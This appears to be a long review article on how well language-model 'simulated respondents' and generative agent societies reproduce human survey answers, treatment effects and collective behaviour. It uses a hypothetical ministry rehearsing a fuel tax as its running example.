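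*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. By contrast, the simulated voters in Verasight's Senate test got the direction of most group differences right but understated their size. In an earlier Verasight test, according to Futurism, GPT-4o-mini exaggerated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 percentage points.

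One likely reason is how researchers collect the answers. Suppose 60% of village drivers and 40% of city residents oppose the fuel tax. If the model always gives the more likely answer, every simulated driver opposes the tax and no simulated city resident does, so a gap of 20 points becomes 100. If the researchers ask for a probability instead, the model's estimates may reflect uncertainty about how much living in a village matters. They might be 52% and 48%, which would shrink the gap to 4 points. Verasight's Senate test used probabilities, and its largest errors were among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are hard to guess from a profile.

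*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Giving every group the survey's overall average would have been more accurate than using the models' separate answers for each group. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a simulation to decide which voters to approach with which message.

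### Too little variety among people with the same profile

Simulated people usually differ from one another less than real people do, which researchers call variance compression. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes.

Variance compression seems to conflict with exaggerated group differences, but a population can have both. The variance of the answers to a question has two parts:

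Var(answer) = variance between profiles + variance among people who share a profile.

Suchecki and Florès built a simulated counterpart for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, from 28 countries, and had two models answer 15 questions about attitudes. The table shows how much of the variation in answers a regression could predict from the profile and how much it could not, with the total variation for real people set at 1.

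| | Predictable from the profile | Not predictable from the profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

In the models' simulated answers, a person's profile matters two to three times as much as it does in real people's answers, and most of the disagreement between people with the same profile is missing. As a result, answers can differ too much between profiles while varying too little across the whole population.

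The same study suggests how some group differences get lost. The models relied heavily on the attributes closest in meaning to the question, and gave personal values more weight than real answers justify. If a prompt mentions that the home-care nurse cares about nature, that may decide her answer about the fuel tax, while the 70 kilometres she drives each day may hardly count.

One suspected cause of variance compression is the training that turns a model into an assistant. Suchecki and Florès cite work reporting that this training reduces the variety of a model's output, though they do not claim that it explains their own results. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* by removing the safety training from three models, and the effects varied greatly between model families. Suchecki and Florès also cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5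 gave almost the same answer every time to some questions on which people disagree, as if there were a correct one.

Ku and colleagues' results also suggest a cause of reduced variety that is not specific to language models. A method that predicts each person's most likely answer will produce less variety than real people do, because it leaves out the variation it cannot predict. Their random forest, a standard statistical method trained on real answers, had 72% of the real standard deviation, while two of the three language models had about 85%. The reduced variety may therefore be partly a result of predicting well, and a user who wants a realistic population has to add the missing variation back.

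Asking the model the same questions again does not reproduce the variation among real people with the same profile. When Suchecki and Florès questioned the same personas three times, the answers varied only 12% as much. This matters for the ministry because a protest needs only a small, very angry minority, and a simulated population that is too uniform may not contain one.

### Real people with no simulated counterpart

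Kumagae and Kaneko asked whether simulated populations contain the right people, and not just the right totals. They treated each respondent as a point defined by answers to 100 questions. For every real person they measured the distance to the nearest simulated one, and took the 95th percentile of these distances, which picks out people whom the simulation represents badly. They then divided by the same quantity for real people and their nearest real neighbours:

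respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(real → simulated) / d₉₅(real → real).

A gap of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would. Higher values mean some real people have nobody like them in the simulation.

Kumagae and Kaneko compared six language models with three statistical methods on two American surveys. The simplest method draws each answer at random from the real distribution for that question, ignoring any connection between a person's answers to different questions. A latent class model does the same within each of two types of respondent, so answers typical of one type tend to occur together. A Gaussian copula reproduces both the distribution for each question and the correlations between pairs of questions.

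| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Independent random answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than a method that assembles people from unrelated answers. The comparison somewhat favors the statistical methods, which had access to the real answers of the people they were scored on, and Kumagae and Kaneko treat them as reference points more than as competitors. The main tests also used fairly small models with little or no reasoning. On the election survey, the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did very slightly better than the independent answers. Showing the models all of a character's earlier answers, instead of up to three, reduced the gap in every case, but no model beat the copula in any setting.

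Some models produced people who clustered around typical views, so unusual respondents had no simulated counterpart. Others, on the election survey, produced combinations of opinions far from those of any real respondent. Generating more people narrowed the gaps only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13.

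Common measures can miss all this. On the World Values Survey, the independent random answers got 0.994 on one popular score for correlations, almost the same as the 0.995 that two halves of the real sample scored against each other. The score compares patterns across demographic groups and doesn't measure whether each person's answers fit together, so a company could truthfully advertise a high score for simulated people whose answers don't.

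### The case for simulated respondents

Defenders can point out that many of these tests measure how well models predict individuals' answers, something few users need. A pollster rarely has to know what one particular person thinks. Suchecki and Florès estimated the average answer of real people with each profile and found that the models' answers correlated with it at 0.59 and 0.55, while real individuals' answers correlated with it at only 0.44. A model is therefore a better guide to the typical person with a given profile than a single real person with that profile, whose answers also reflect individual quirks. Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for testing questionnaires and comparing broad segments of the population, but not for standing in for individuals.

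Market research offers some support. Suchecki and Florès cite work by the consultancy PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about personal-care products. Simulated shoppers wrote free-text reactions, which software converted into ratings. When products were ranked by how likely people were to buy them, the simulated rankings matched the human ones about 90% as well as repeated human samples match each other. Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave moderately accurate averages for Singapore, which earlier studies had mostly ignored, but understated the variety of opinion.

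Ku and colleagues make a stronger case, because they tested how well models predicted individual people's answers that the models had not seen. They used a survey of 1,206 people taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections. For each person, the models received five demographic facts and the answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. The best model predicted 52% of the answers exactly, compared with 58% for a random forest trained on about 960 people from the same survey. Ku and colleagues stress that the model came within six points without training on any of the respondents.

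The result looks weaker given that always guessing the most common answer scores 47%. The model beat that by about 5 points and the random forest by about 12, so the model achieved a little under half of the random forest's gain. The prompt also told the model how the whole population had answered each question, which a ministry would not know about a tax it had yet to announce. Performance also depended heavily on the subject. The models did as well as the random forest on which party would best improve welfare (67% against 66%), but scored only 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, where the random forest scored 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models evasive on this question, the most sensitive in Taiwanese politics.

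### Companies that sell simulated respondents

Companies are already selling simulated respondents while this debate continues. Besides Simile, the market includes Aaru, which investors have valued at $1 billion. The established polling firms Ipsos and Qualtrics are also developing simulated panels. Some results reach the public without being labeled as simulated. In March 2026, the news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the finding came from Aaru's language models.

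Running a simulated survey again is a poor way for buyers to check its accuracy. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, generated 21 simulated versions with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and collected three human samples for comparison. The simulated samples could reproduce their own earlier results surprisingly well without matching the human responses as closely.

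## Predicting how people respond to an intervention

To choose between a leaflet and a rebate, the ministry planning the fuel tax needs to know each one's treatment effect, which is the change it causes in people's responses.

To simulate a treatment effect, software puts the same question to each simulated respondent twice, in separate conversations, and includes the leaflet's text in only one of the two prompts. It then subtracts:

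simulated effect = average answer with the leaflet − average answer without it.

Real people can't unread a leaflet, so a real experiment splits them at random into two groups and compares the groups' averages. Suppose the ministry did both, for two proposals:

| Support for the fuel tax | No message | Leaflet | Rebate paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 30% | 32% (+2) | 38% (+8) |
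| Simulated voters | 30% | 45% (+15) | 36% (+6) |

A pollster who checked the simulation before the campaign would find no error, but the ministry would still choose the leaflet and gain 2 points instead of 8. The error in a simulated effect is the error in the average answer with the message minus the error in the average answer without it. For the leaflet, this is 13 − 0. A poll taken before the campaign can measure only the second of these errors.

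### Evidence from 70 survey experiments

The best evidence that simulations can predict an intervention's effects comes from a study that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 answered as a cross-section of Americans who had seen each version of the material, and the researchers compared its average answers across versions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so it can't be explained by GPT-4 having seen the results in training.

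GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says its estimates were typically about twice the real size, and that averaging them with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Correlation does not measure this kind of error. If three announcements raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points and the simulation predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1. The ministry would pick the right announcement but get half the gain it expected. Halving every estimate would fix this only if the factor of two also held for the ministry's own model and topic.

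The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that each try many interventions on the same outcome. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in these studies than with the effects in the 70 unrelated experiments, but still about as well as those of pooled expert forecasters. One likely reason for the drop is that interventions within a megastudy resemble one another, so their effects differ in less obvious ways. A ministry comparing eight wordings of one announcement would face the same difficulty.

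Strategies also depend on interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Every conditional step in a strategy assumes one. For example, a rebate might win people over only if the hauliers' union has not yet condemned the tax. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

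Companies that sell simulated respondents usually advertise how closely the answers resemble real ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) questioned whether checking this resemblance can support causal conclusions in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Li and Ji (2026) then used the same simulated people to measure both how closely their answers matched real ones and how accurately they predicted treatment effects, in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*.

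Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate interventions or none. The interventions included reading a statement of the scientific consensus and writing a letter as one's future self. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which was the number of trees (up to eight) that participants earned by working on a task. Li and Ji gave three models each participant's profile and the text of any intervention that person had received, then compared the models with two standard regressions. All errors are in points on a 100-point scale.

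| | Error in individual answers | Error in treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models matched people's answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors on effects were about twice as large. The comparison favors the regressions, however, because Li and Ji trained a separate one for each intervention, using data from 80% of the people who had received it. The ministry would have such data only after running the experiment, so the regressions are a benchmark for what can be predicted from human data, not an alternative to the models. The models tested, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were also small and are now old.

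More troublingly, a prompt that makes a simulation's answers more realistic can make its predictions of an intervention's effects worse. Li and Ji chose among prompts by looking only at people who had received no intervention, as a ministry would have to do before its campaign. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included the responses of six similar real people. It increased the error on effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, and for Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of action the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. In another prompt, Li and Ji told the model to reason from the person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. This improved the estimates of effects in eight of nine combinations and reduced the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, not far above that of the regressions. Choosing by realism alone would not have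 consistently led to this prompt.

Realism was no better as a guide to where a simulation would work. Across countries, the rank correlation between the error in answers and the error in effects was only 0.10. Two other climate experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship.

Part of the explanation may be that prompts leave facts about a character unstated. Li and Ji warn that a model may fill in those facts differently when the intervention is present. If the prompt contains a government leaflet, for example, the model may simulate a home-care nurse who reads government leaflets. The simulation would then compare two different nurses, and the difference between them would look like an effect of the leaflet. The models were also better at estimating the effects of interventions based on social norms than of those that rely on an imagined experience, such as the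 letter from one's future self. That is a bad sign for simulating a fuel tax, which most drivers will experience at the pump rather than read about.

### What people say and what they do

The largest errors in Li and Ji's study were in predicting what people would do. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with the number of trees they worked for. Psychologists call this the attitude-behaviour gap. People often hold an opinion without acting on it because acting takes time, money or effort. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, and the prompt about values and obligations raised it to 0.75. The model seems to have inferred people's actions partly from their opinions.

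Li and Ji tested this by reversing the arguments in three interventions. The model's estimates for belief and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but its estimates for action followed no consistent pattern. Li and Ji also told the model that behaviour usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes. This instruction reduced the error on action by about 2 points for the consensus message, made almost no difference for a message about social norms and increased the error by 8 points for the future-self letter. The prompt that tied action most tightly to belief also gave the best overall estimates of effects, so the exaggerated link can't account for all of the error.

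A ministry planning a fuel tax wants to know how many drivers will leave the car at home and how many will block a road, but people's opinions of the tax are weak evidence of either. A simulation that derives actions from opinions may wrongly predict that a leaflet that calms people down will also end the roadblocks.

### Centaur and its critics

An obvious remedy is to train a model on what people do. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 on psychology experiments in which people made choices, such as which of several options to bet on. The data included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). The resulting model predicted the choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task.

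Predicting a choice is easier than simulating a person. In a prediction test, the model sees what someone chose in the first 20 rounds and guesses round 21. In a simulation, it must produce every round itself, so an early mistake becomes part of the history it continues from. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur in simulations, including on a task where people have to adapt when the better option changes. Centaur's behaviour diverged systematically from people's, even though its predictions were accurate. This failure matters more to a strategist than the accurate predictions, because the simulated union has to play out a whole dispute.

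Pirolli makes a different objection, that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it, and so leads away from a unified theory of the mind. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* accepts that an opaque model could be a useful simulated participant, provided that it generalises to new situations. A ministry could accept an opaque model too, but no past experiment covers a situation like its new tax. Without an account of why people choose as they do, it is hard to know when the model's predictions will be wrong.

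### Stronger models: better forecasts, worse simulated crowds

Newer models still exaggerate effects. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as participants in 15 published experiments. They measured effects by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. The three models' values differed from the human ones by between 1.25 and 3.9 on average. The baseline, an older-style open model called Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, was off by 0.8.

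Variance compression explains much of this. If a message moves real people by 4 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 20, d is 0.2. If simulated people also move by 4 points but their answers have a standard deviation of only 2, d is 2. A ministry that measures effects in percentage points avoids this part of the problem. But the models also got the direction wrong for about one effect in five, even on experiments whose results may well have been in their training data.

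Ye and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6 to reproduce both the averages and the spread of human answers, and called the model Chiron. Few experimenters publish individual responses, so the researchers constructed artificial respondents whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects of 63 other experiments. Chiron's predictions of d were off by 0.22, and it got the direction right for 90% of effects. It also correctly predicted no effect in 14 comparisons where people had shown none, while the other models did so in between two and five. Training on experiments therefore seems to help a great deal, at least for new studies of a familiar type.

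The strongest models predict much better when they don't have to role-play anyone. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics experiments and asked directly for the effects. Almost all the studies were randomised, and many were field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. Their topics included property tax appeals, rewards for using less electricity at peak times and help for job seekers. Vivalt counted only results that became public after a model's training data ended.

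GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question with 30% support. Because many real effects are also small, Astra's error should be compared with that of simple guesses. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The exaggeration had nearly disappeared. When Vivalt fitted a line relating real effects to Astra's forecasts, the slope was 0.86, whereas forecasts double the size of the real effects would give a slope of about 0.5. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For every model except the oldest, GPT-5.1, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained between 75% and 83%.

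Earlier work on field experiments was less encouraging. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and those run outside the West. The experiments were already published, so GPT-4 may have scored higher because it had seen their results in training.

Vivalt's sample probably makes the models look somewhat more accurate than they are. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans could be matched to a published result and passed the quality checks, and forecasts tended to be better for longer plans. The models made very large errors on a few papers, which account for much of the total error. These would be the dangerous cases for a strategist, who loses most when the public reacts in a way nobody foresaw.

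### Why the findings differ, and what a ministry could do

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies set the models different tasks. GPT-4 did well at ranking effects on what Americans say in surveys, while Li and Ji asked smaller models to predict the size of effects in 62 countries, including effects on action. Accuracy also depends on how familiar the situation is. Anthis and colleagues list generalisation beyond well-studied populations and methods as an open challenge, and a new tax in the middle of a political crisis is further from the training data than another message about climate science. Vivalt's results show that actions can be predicted, but those results come from strong models that were given a detailed plan and asked to forecast.

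A rehearsal could borrow from this. Whenever the ministry makes a move, the software could ask a model, acting as an outside expert, to forecast the public's response, and then adjust the simulated voters to match. Nobody has shown that this stays accurate over a long series of moves, where each forecast would build on the last. A planner comparing thousands of announcements could also still choose one because the model overestimated the public's response to it.

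For a single decision, the safer course is to combine the simulation with a small real experiment. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out how to do this without letting the model's errors bias the result. In its simplest form, the method estimates each group's average as

average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) in the human sample.

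If the model predicts 45% support among people who get the leaflet, and real answers in the pilot come out 13 points lower than predicted, the corrected figure is 32%. The model reduces the random error in this figure by an amount that depends on how well it predicts differences between individuals. If the correlation between predictions and real answers is r, a well-tuned version of the method removes at most a share r² of the variance. The digital twins in the 19-study test had an average correlation of about 0.2, so they would remove at most about 4%, and the ministry could interview 96 people instead of 100. The method also requires an action that the ministry can first try on a small group, such as sending a leaflet, so it can't be used for an event like a hauliers' strike.

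## Simulated societies of many agents

Organising a protest, unlike answering a survey, requires people to talk to one another. To rehearse a fuel tax, the ministry would need simulated drivers who hear about the tax from a colleague, argue about it over dinner and notice when their neighbours start blocking a road. This calls for an agent-based model, a simulation in which many agents follow rules and their interactions produce the overall outcome. Programmers traditionally wrote these rules, but a generative agent uses a language model, with a memory and a planning routine, to decide what a character does next.

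### How a generative agent works

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a village that looks like a simple video game and has 25 characters run by the model behind ChatGPT at the time. A character's full history was too long for the model's prompt, and irrelevant memories made the model's responses less focused. The program therefore stored the history outside the model and selected the memories that mattered at each moment.

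1. *Record.* Each character starts with a paragraph about their job, family and acquaintances. Everything they then see or do goes into a "memory stream", a list of dated sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty."
2. *Retrieve.* Before the model decides anything, the program scores every memory by recency + importance + relevance, each scaled from 0 to 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 by the language model, which gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt.
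3. *Reflect.* When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model reads the last 100 memories and suggests three questions about them. It then draws general conclusions, and the program stores these as new memories.
4. *Plan.* The model outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides them into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a student called Klaus would have lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one.
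5. *React.* At each time step, the model decides whether what the character has just noticed is a reason to change the plan or start a conversation.

Suppose a simulated home-care nurse is deciding whether to join a roadblock. Her memory of yesterday's breakfast might score 0.9 for recency, 0 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.0. Her memory of last week's argument with her employer about fuel costs might score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, a total of 2.0. The argument therefore goes into the prompt, and the breakfast probably doesn't. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, a 2026 paper on memory for AI systems, reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

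Reflection matters when frequent events are a poor guide to an agent's preferences. When an interviewer asked Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, the version without reflection picked a dormitory neighbour he often passed in the corridor. The version with reflection picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

### What happened in Smallville

The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, the intention of running for mayor. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers traced each case to a conversation in the character's memory. Twelve characters heard about the party from others, and five of them came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but never put it in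 their plans.

To judge the characters, 100 people watched replays of the characters' lives and ranked several sets of answers to interview questions by believability. The full design came first, with a rating of 29.9 on a scale like the one used for chess players. Versions without reflection, or without reflection and planning, came next. Answers written by crowdworkers playing the characters scored 23.0, and a version with no access to the memory stream scored 21.2.

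The ranking shows that memory, reflection and planning make characters more convincing to an audience. Smallville has no real counterpart, so the ranking is no evidence that a real village would behave the same way. Some characters made obvious mistakes, like entering shops after closing time, and one described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. A ministry would worry more about believable mistakes, such as a rumour that spreads at a plausible but wrong speed.

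### A million agents, and what they leave out

Simulating two days in the lives of 25 people took several days and cost thousands of dollars. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one.

Developers have made this trade-off in different ways. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, stays close to Smallville's level of detail and uses a language model as a game master to decide the results of characters' actions. AgentSociety simulates city life for thousands of people to test public policies. Project Sid put agents into the video game *Minecraft*, where they took on different jobs and spread memes and a religion. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, note that Project Sid's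 developers relied on a general similarity to human behaviour, without rigorous benchmarks.

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) simulated the social networks X and Reddit with up to a million users. It used a small language model with 8 billion parameters and kept most users inactive most of the time. In the largest run, which had 60 time steps, each ordinary user had a 1% chance of becoming active at each step, so about 55% of them (0.99⁶⁰) would never have done anything.

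*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further, with 500 million synthetic Chinese household profiles. Simulating a decision about borrowing for a large purchase for 12 million of these households took 14 graphics processors about four hours. The households don't interact. Each one chooses from a list of options, and ordinary accounting software calculates its finances for the next twelve months.

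| | Simulated population | What each member does |
|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 people | Remembers, plans and talks for two days |
| OASIS, largest run | 1 million users | Becomes active 0.6 times on average, over three simulated hours |
| S²-MAS | 12 million households | Picks one of three options, alone, in each of two scenarios |

The simulation's size did not make its households realistic. The model that makes their choices answered real survey questions correctly 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always guessing the most common answer. All 2.4 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase in both scenarios. In a smaller test, raising the purchase price and credit limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the prompts were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese.

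A separate test by Li and colleagues shows how rehearsing a tax can mislead. They used several models to predict the yearly spending of 1,060 real households around China's 2018 income tax cut. The model with the smallest error for individual households predicted that a tax cut worth 221 yuan would reduce average household spending by 904 yuan, whereas a standard economic model predicted an increase of 250 yuan. Li and Ji's climate study similarly found realistic answers but wrong effects.

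### What researchers have validated

Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025 for simulations in which language-model agents influence one another and are meant to behave like people. They found 35 and recorded how each was validated.

| Main method of validation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Similarity to well-known social patterns | 14 |
| Judgement by people or by language models | 12 |
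| Comparison with data from real people | 12 |
| Other methods | 3 |

The numbers add up to 41, so some studies apparently had more than one main method. Fifteen of the 35 relied only on subjective assessments. In some cases a language model judged the output of other language models, which is circular. Similarity to known patterns is also weak evidence because of leakage. A model may produce echo chambers because it has read about them.

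About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. But many compared the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects users, checking that the users' posts sound realistic doesn't help much. Most studies also reported a single run, even though the same simulation can turn out differently each time. Cost is one reason. The reviewers estimate that a modest simulation with 100 agents cost $5 per run with OpenAI's cheapest model in 2025, and $100 with a more capable one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs.

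OASIS is among the better-tested systems. Yang and colleagues gave it the profiles and connections of real users and compared the simulated spread of 198 posts with their real spread. The typical error was about 30%. The simulation got the number of people reached roughly right, but its chains of reposts were too short. The ministry would therefore underestimate how far a rumour about the tax travels from its source.

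A good result on one network may not carry over to another. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) tested several ways of imitating social media users in English and German. They conclude that researchers should check a simulation against real behaviour in the same setting they fitted it to.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) offers the most systematic comparison with human groups, using a set of tests called SILICA on twelve language models. In one game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so the group gains when everyone contributes, but each player gains by holding back. People typically contribute about half their points at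 first and about 15% after ten rounds.

Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change, and one contributed less. In a simple rule-based model, where players cooperate if others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as they do among people. Letting players pay to punish one another raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. A ministry relying on such agents could correctly predict the first week of a dispute but wrongly predict that fines would lead to more illegal roadblocks.

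All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results don't show how the strongest current models would behave.

### How one person's error spreads

Errors about individuals do little harm if people act independently. Suppose the simulation misjudges each driver's monthly fuel spending by about 20 euros, too high for some and too low for others. The average over 10,000 drivers is then off by only about 20/√10,000 = 0.2 euros.

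Errors that the agents share don't cancel, and social influence can enlarge them. Suppose a person's support for the tax moves by k points whenever average support moves by one point. If the simulation starts with everyone's support e points too high, the final error is

e + ke + k²e + … = e/(1 − k), for k between −1 and 1.

With k = 0.8, an error of 2 points grows to 10. Influence can also be negative, as when drivers who see a queue at one petrol station go to another. With k = −0.5, an error of 2 points shrinks to 1.3.

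Protests are harder to predict because they can jump from almost no one to almost everyone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this in 1978 with a threshold model, in which each person joins once a certain number of others have joined. In a town with 100 drivers, for example, one will block the road alone, another will join once there is one protester, a third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first driver brings in the second, the two of them bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are blocking the road. The table shows what happens if a simulation makes a few of the most militant drivers slightly more typical.

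| Thresholds of the 100 drivers | Average threshold | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| The same, but the driver who needed 3 others needs 4 | 49.51 | 3 |
| The same, but the four most militant drivers all need 4 others | 49.6 | 0 |

No poll could tell these three towns apart.

The example is deliberately fragile, since a single driver can break the chain, but the same problem arises in a large population with smoothly distributed thresholds. If F(r) is the share of people who will join once a share r is protesting, a protest that starts from zero grows until r = F(r). If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 13 points, practically everyone ends up joining. If the standard deviation is 11 points instead, the protest stops at less than 2% of the population. Ku and colleagues found that two of their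 three language models compressed variance by about this much. A simulation with this modest flaw could predict almost no protest against the fuel tax when the tax is about to bring the country to a halt.

Bin Tareaf took 24 agents that had settled on a shared name for something and added a committed minority that always used a different name. In human groups, such a minority wins over the rest once it reaches 21% to 25% of the group. None of the language models tested tipped in that range. Two tipped at 20%, five needed a minority of 30% or more, and in two others the minority never won, even at 40%.

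### Agents that agree too easily

Smallville's characters were unusually polite. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended conversations by telling him how good it had been to talk. Isabella rarely refused suggestions for her party, even ones that didn't suit her, such as a Shakespeare reading and a networking event. Over time she adopted other characters' interests. Park and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions caused this behaviour. *SimBench* (2025), a comparison of 45 models, also found a trade-off between standard training for helpful behaviour and simulating diverse opinions.

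Agents can also follow negative opinion more readily than people do. Yang and colleagues repeated an experiment in which researchers gave new comments an initial like or dislike. After a like, the agents behaved much as people do. After a dislike, people tended to correct the score upwards, while the agents added more dislikes or gave fewer likes. In another OASIS experiment, 196 agents who started with cautious views discussed whether a writer should take a risk on a great novel, and their advice grew more cautious over time. A language model judged the change, so this evidence is weaker.

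However, the simulated South Korean citizens who deliberated about nuclear reactors gave too little weight to one another's arguments. A ministry therefore can't assume that its agents are always too easily influenced and correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount.

Agents can appear to agree without influencing one another. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, several models agreed from their first interaction, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the list in a different order, those models still converged on the same name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50 or fewer. Much of what looked like a society forming a convention in the original result came from the order of the list.

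Several possible remedies have measured results:

- *Selfish characters.* In a game where two players choose between cooperating and betraying each other, people cooperate 20% to 50% of the time. Two models that always cooperated stopped entirely when the prompt gave them self-interested personas. A researcher could mix the two kinds of agent to get the human average, but would then be choosing the result.
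- *Reasoning before acting.* Telling one model to think step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points. This also overshoots the human range.
- *Removing safety training.* In the discussion about the novel, a model without safety training drifted further towards extreme views.
- *Training on human data.* This helped Ye and colleagues' model Chiron to predict experiments, but those experiments measured individual responses, so they leave open whether groups of such agents would behave like groups of people.

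### Hypotheses or forecasts

Defenders can fairly reply that the method is young and the models are improving quickly. Anthis and colleagues consider its main problems tractable, including bias, too little diversity and excessive agreeableness. They think simulations are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies. *SimBench* found that larger models simulate people better.

SILICA offers mixed support for this optimism. In one of its games, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 more. The choices of four models from one family came steadily closer to people's as model size increased from 4 to 32 billion parameters. But in the cooperation game, where people cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, the same models cooperated 0%, 100%, 85% and 95% of the time, from smallest to largest.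 Better reasoning won't necessarily help, because people often reason badly. The only model in the study with special training in reasoning responded best to changed incentives, but its behaviour was no closer to people's.

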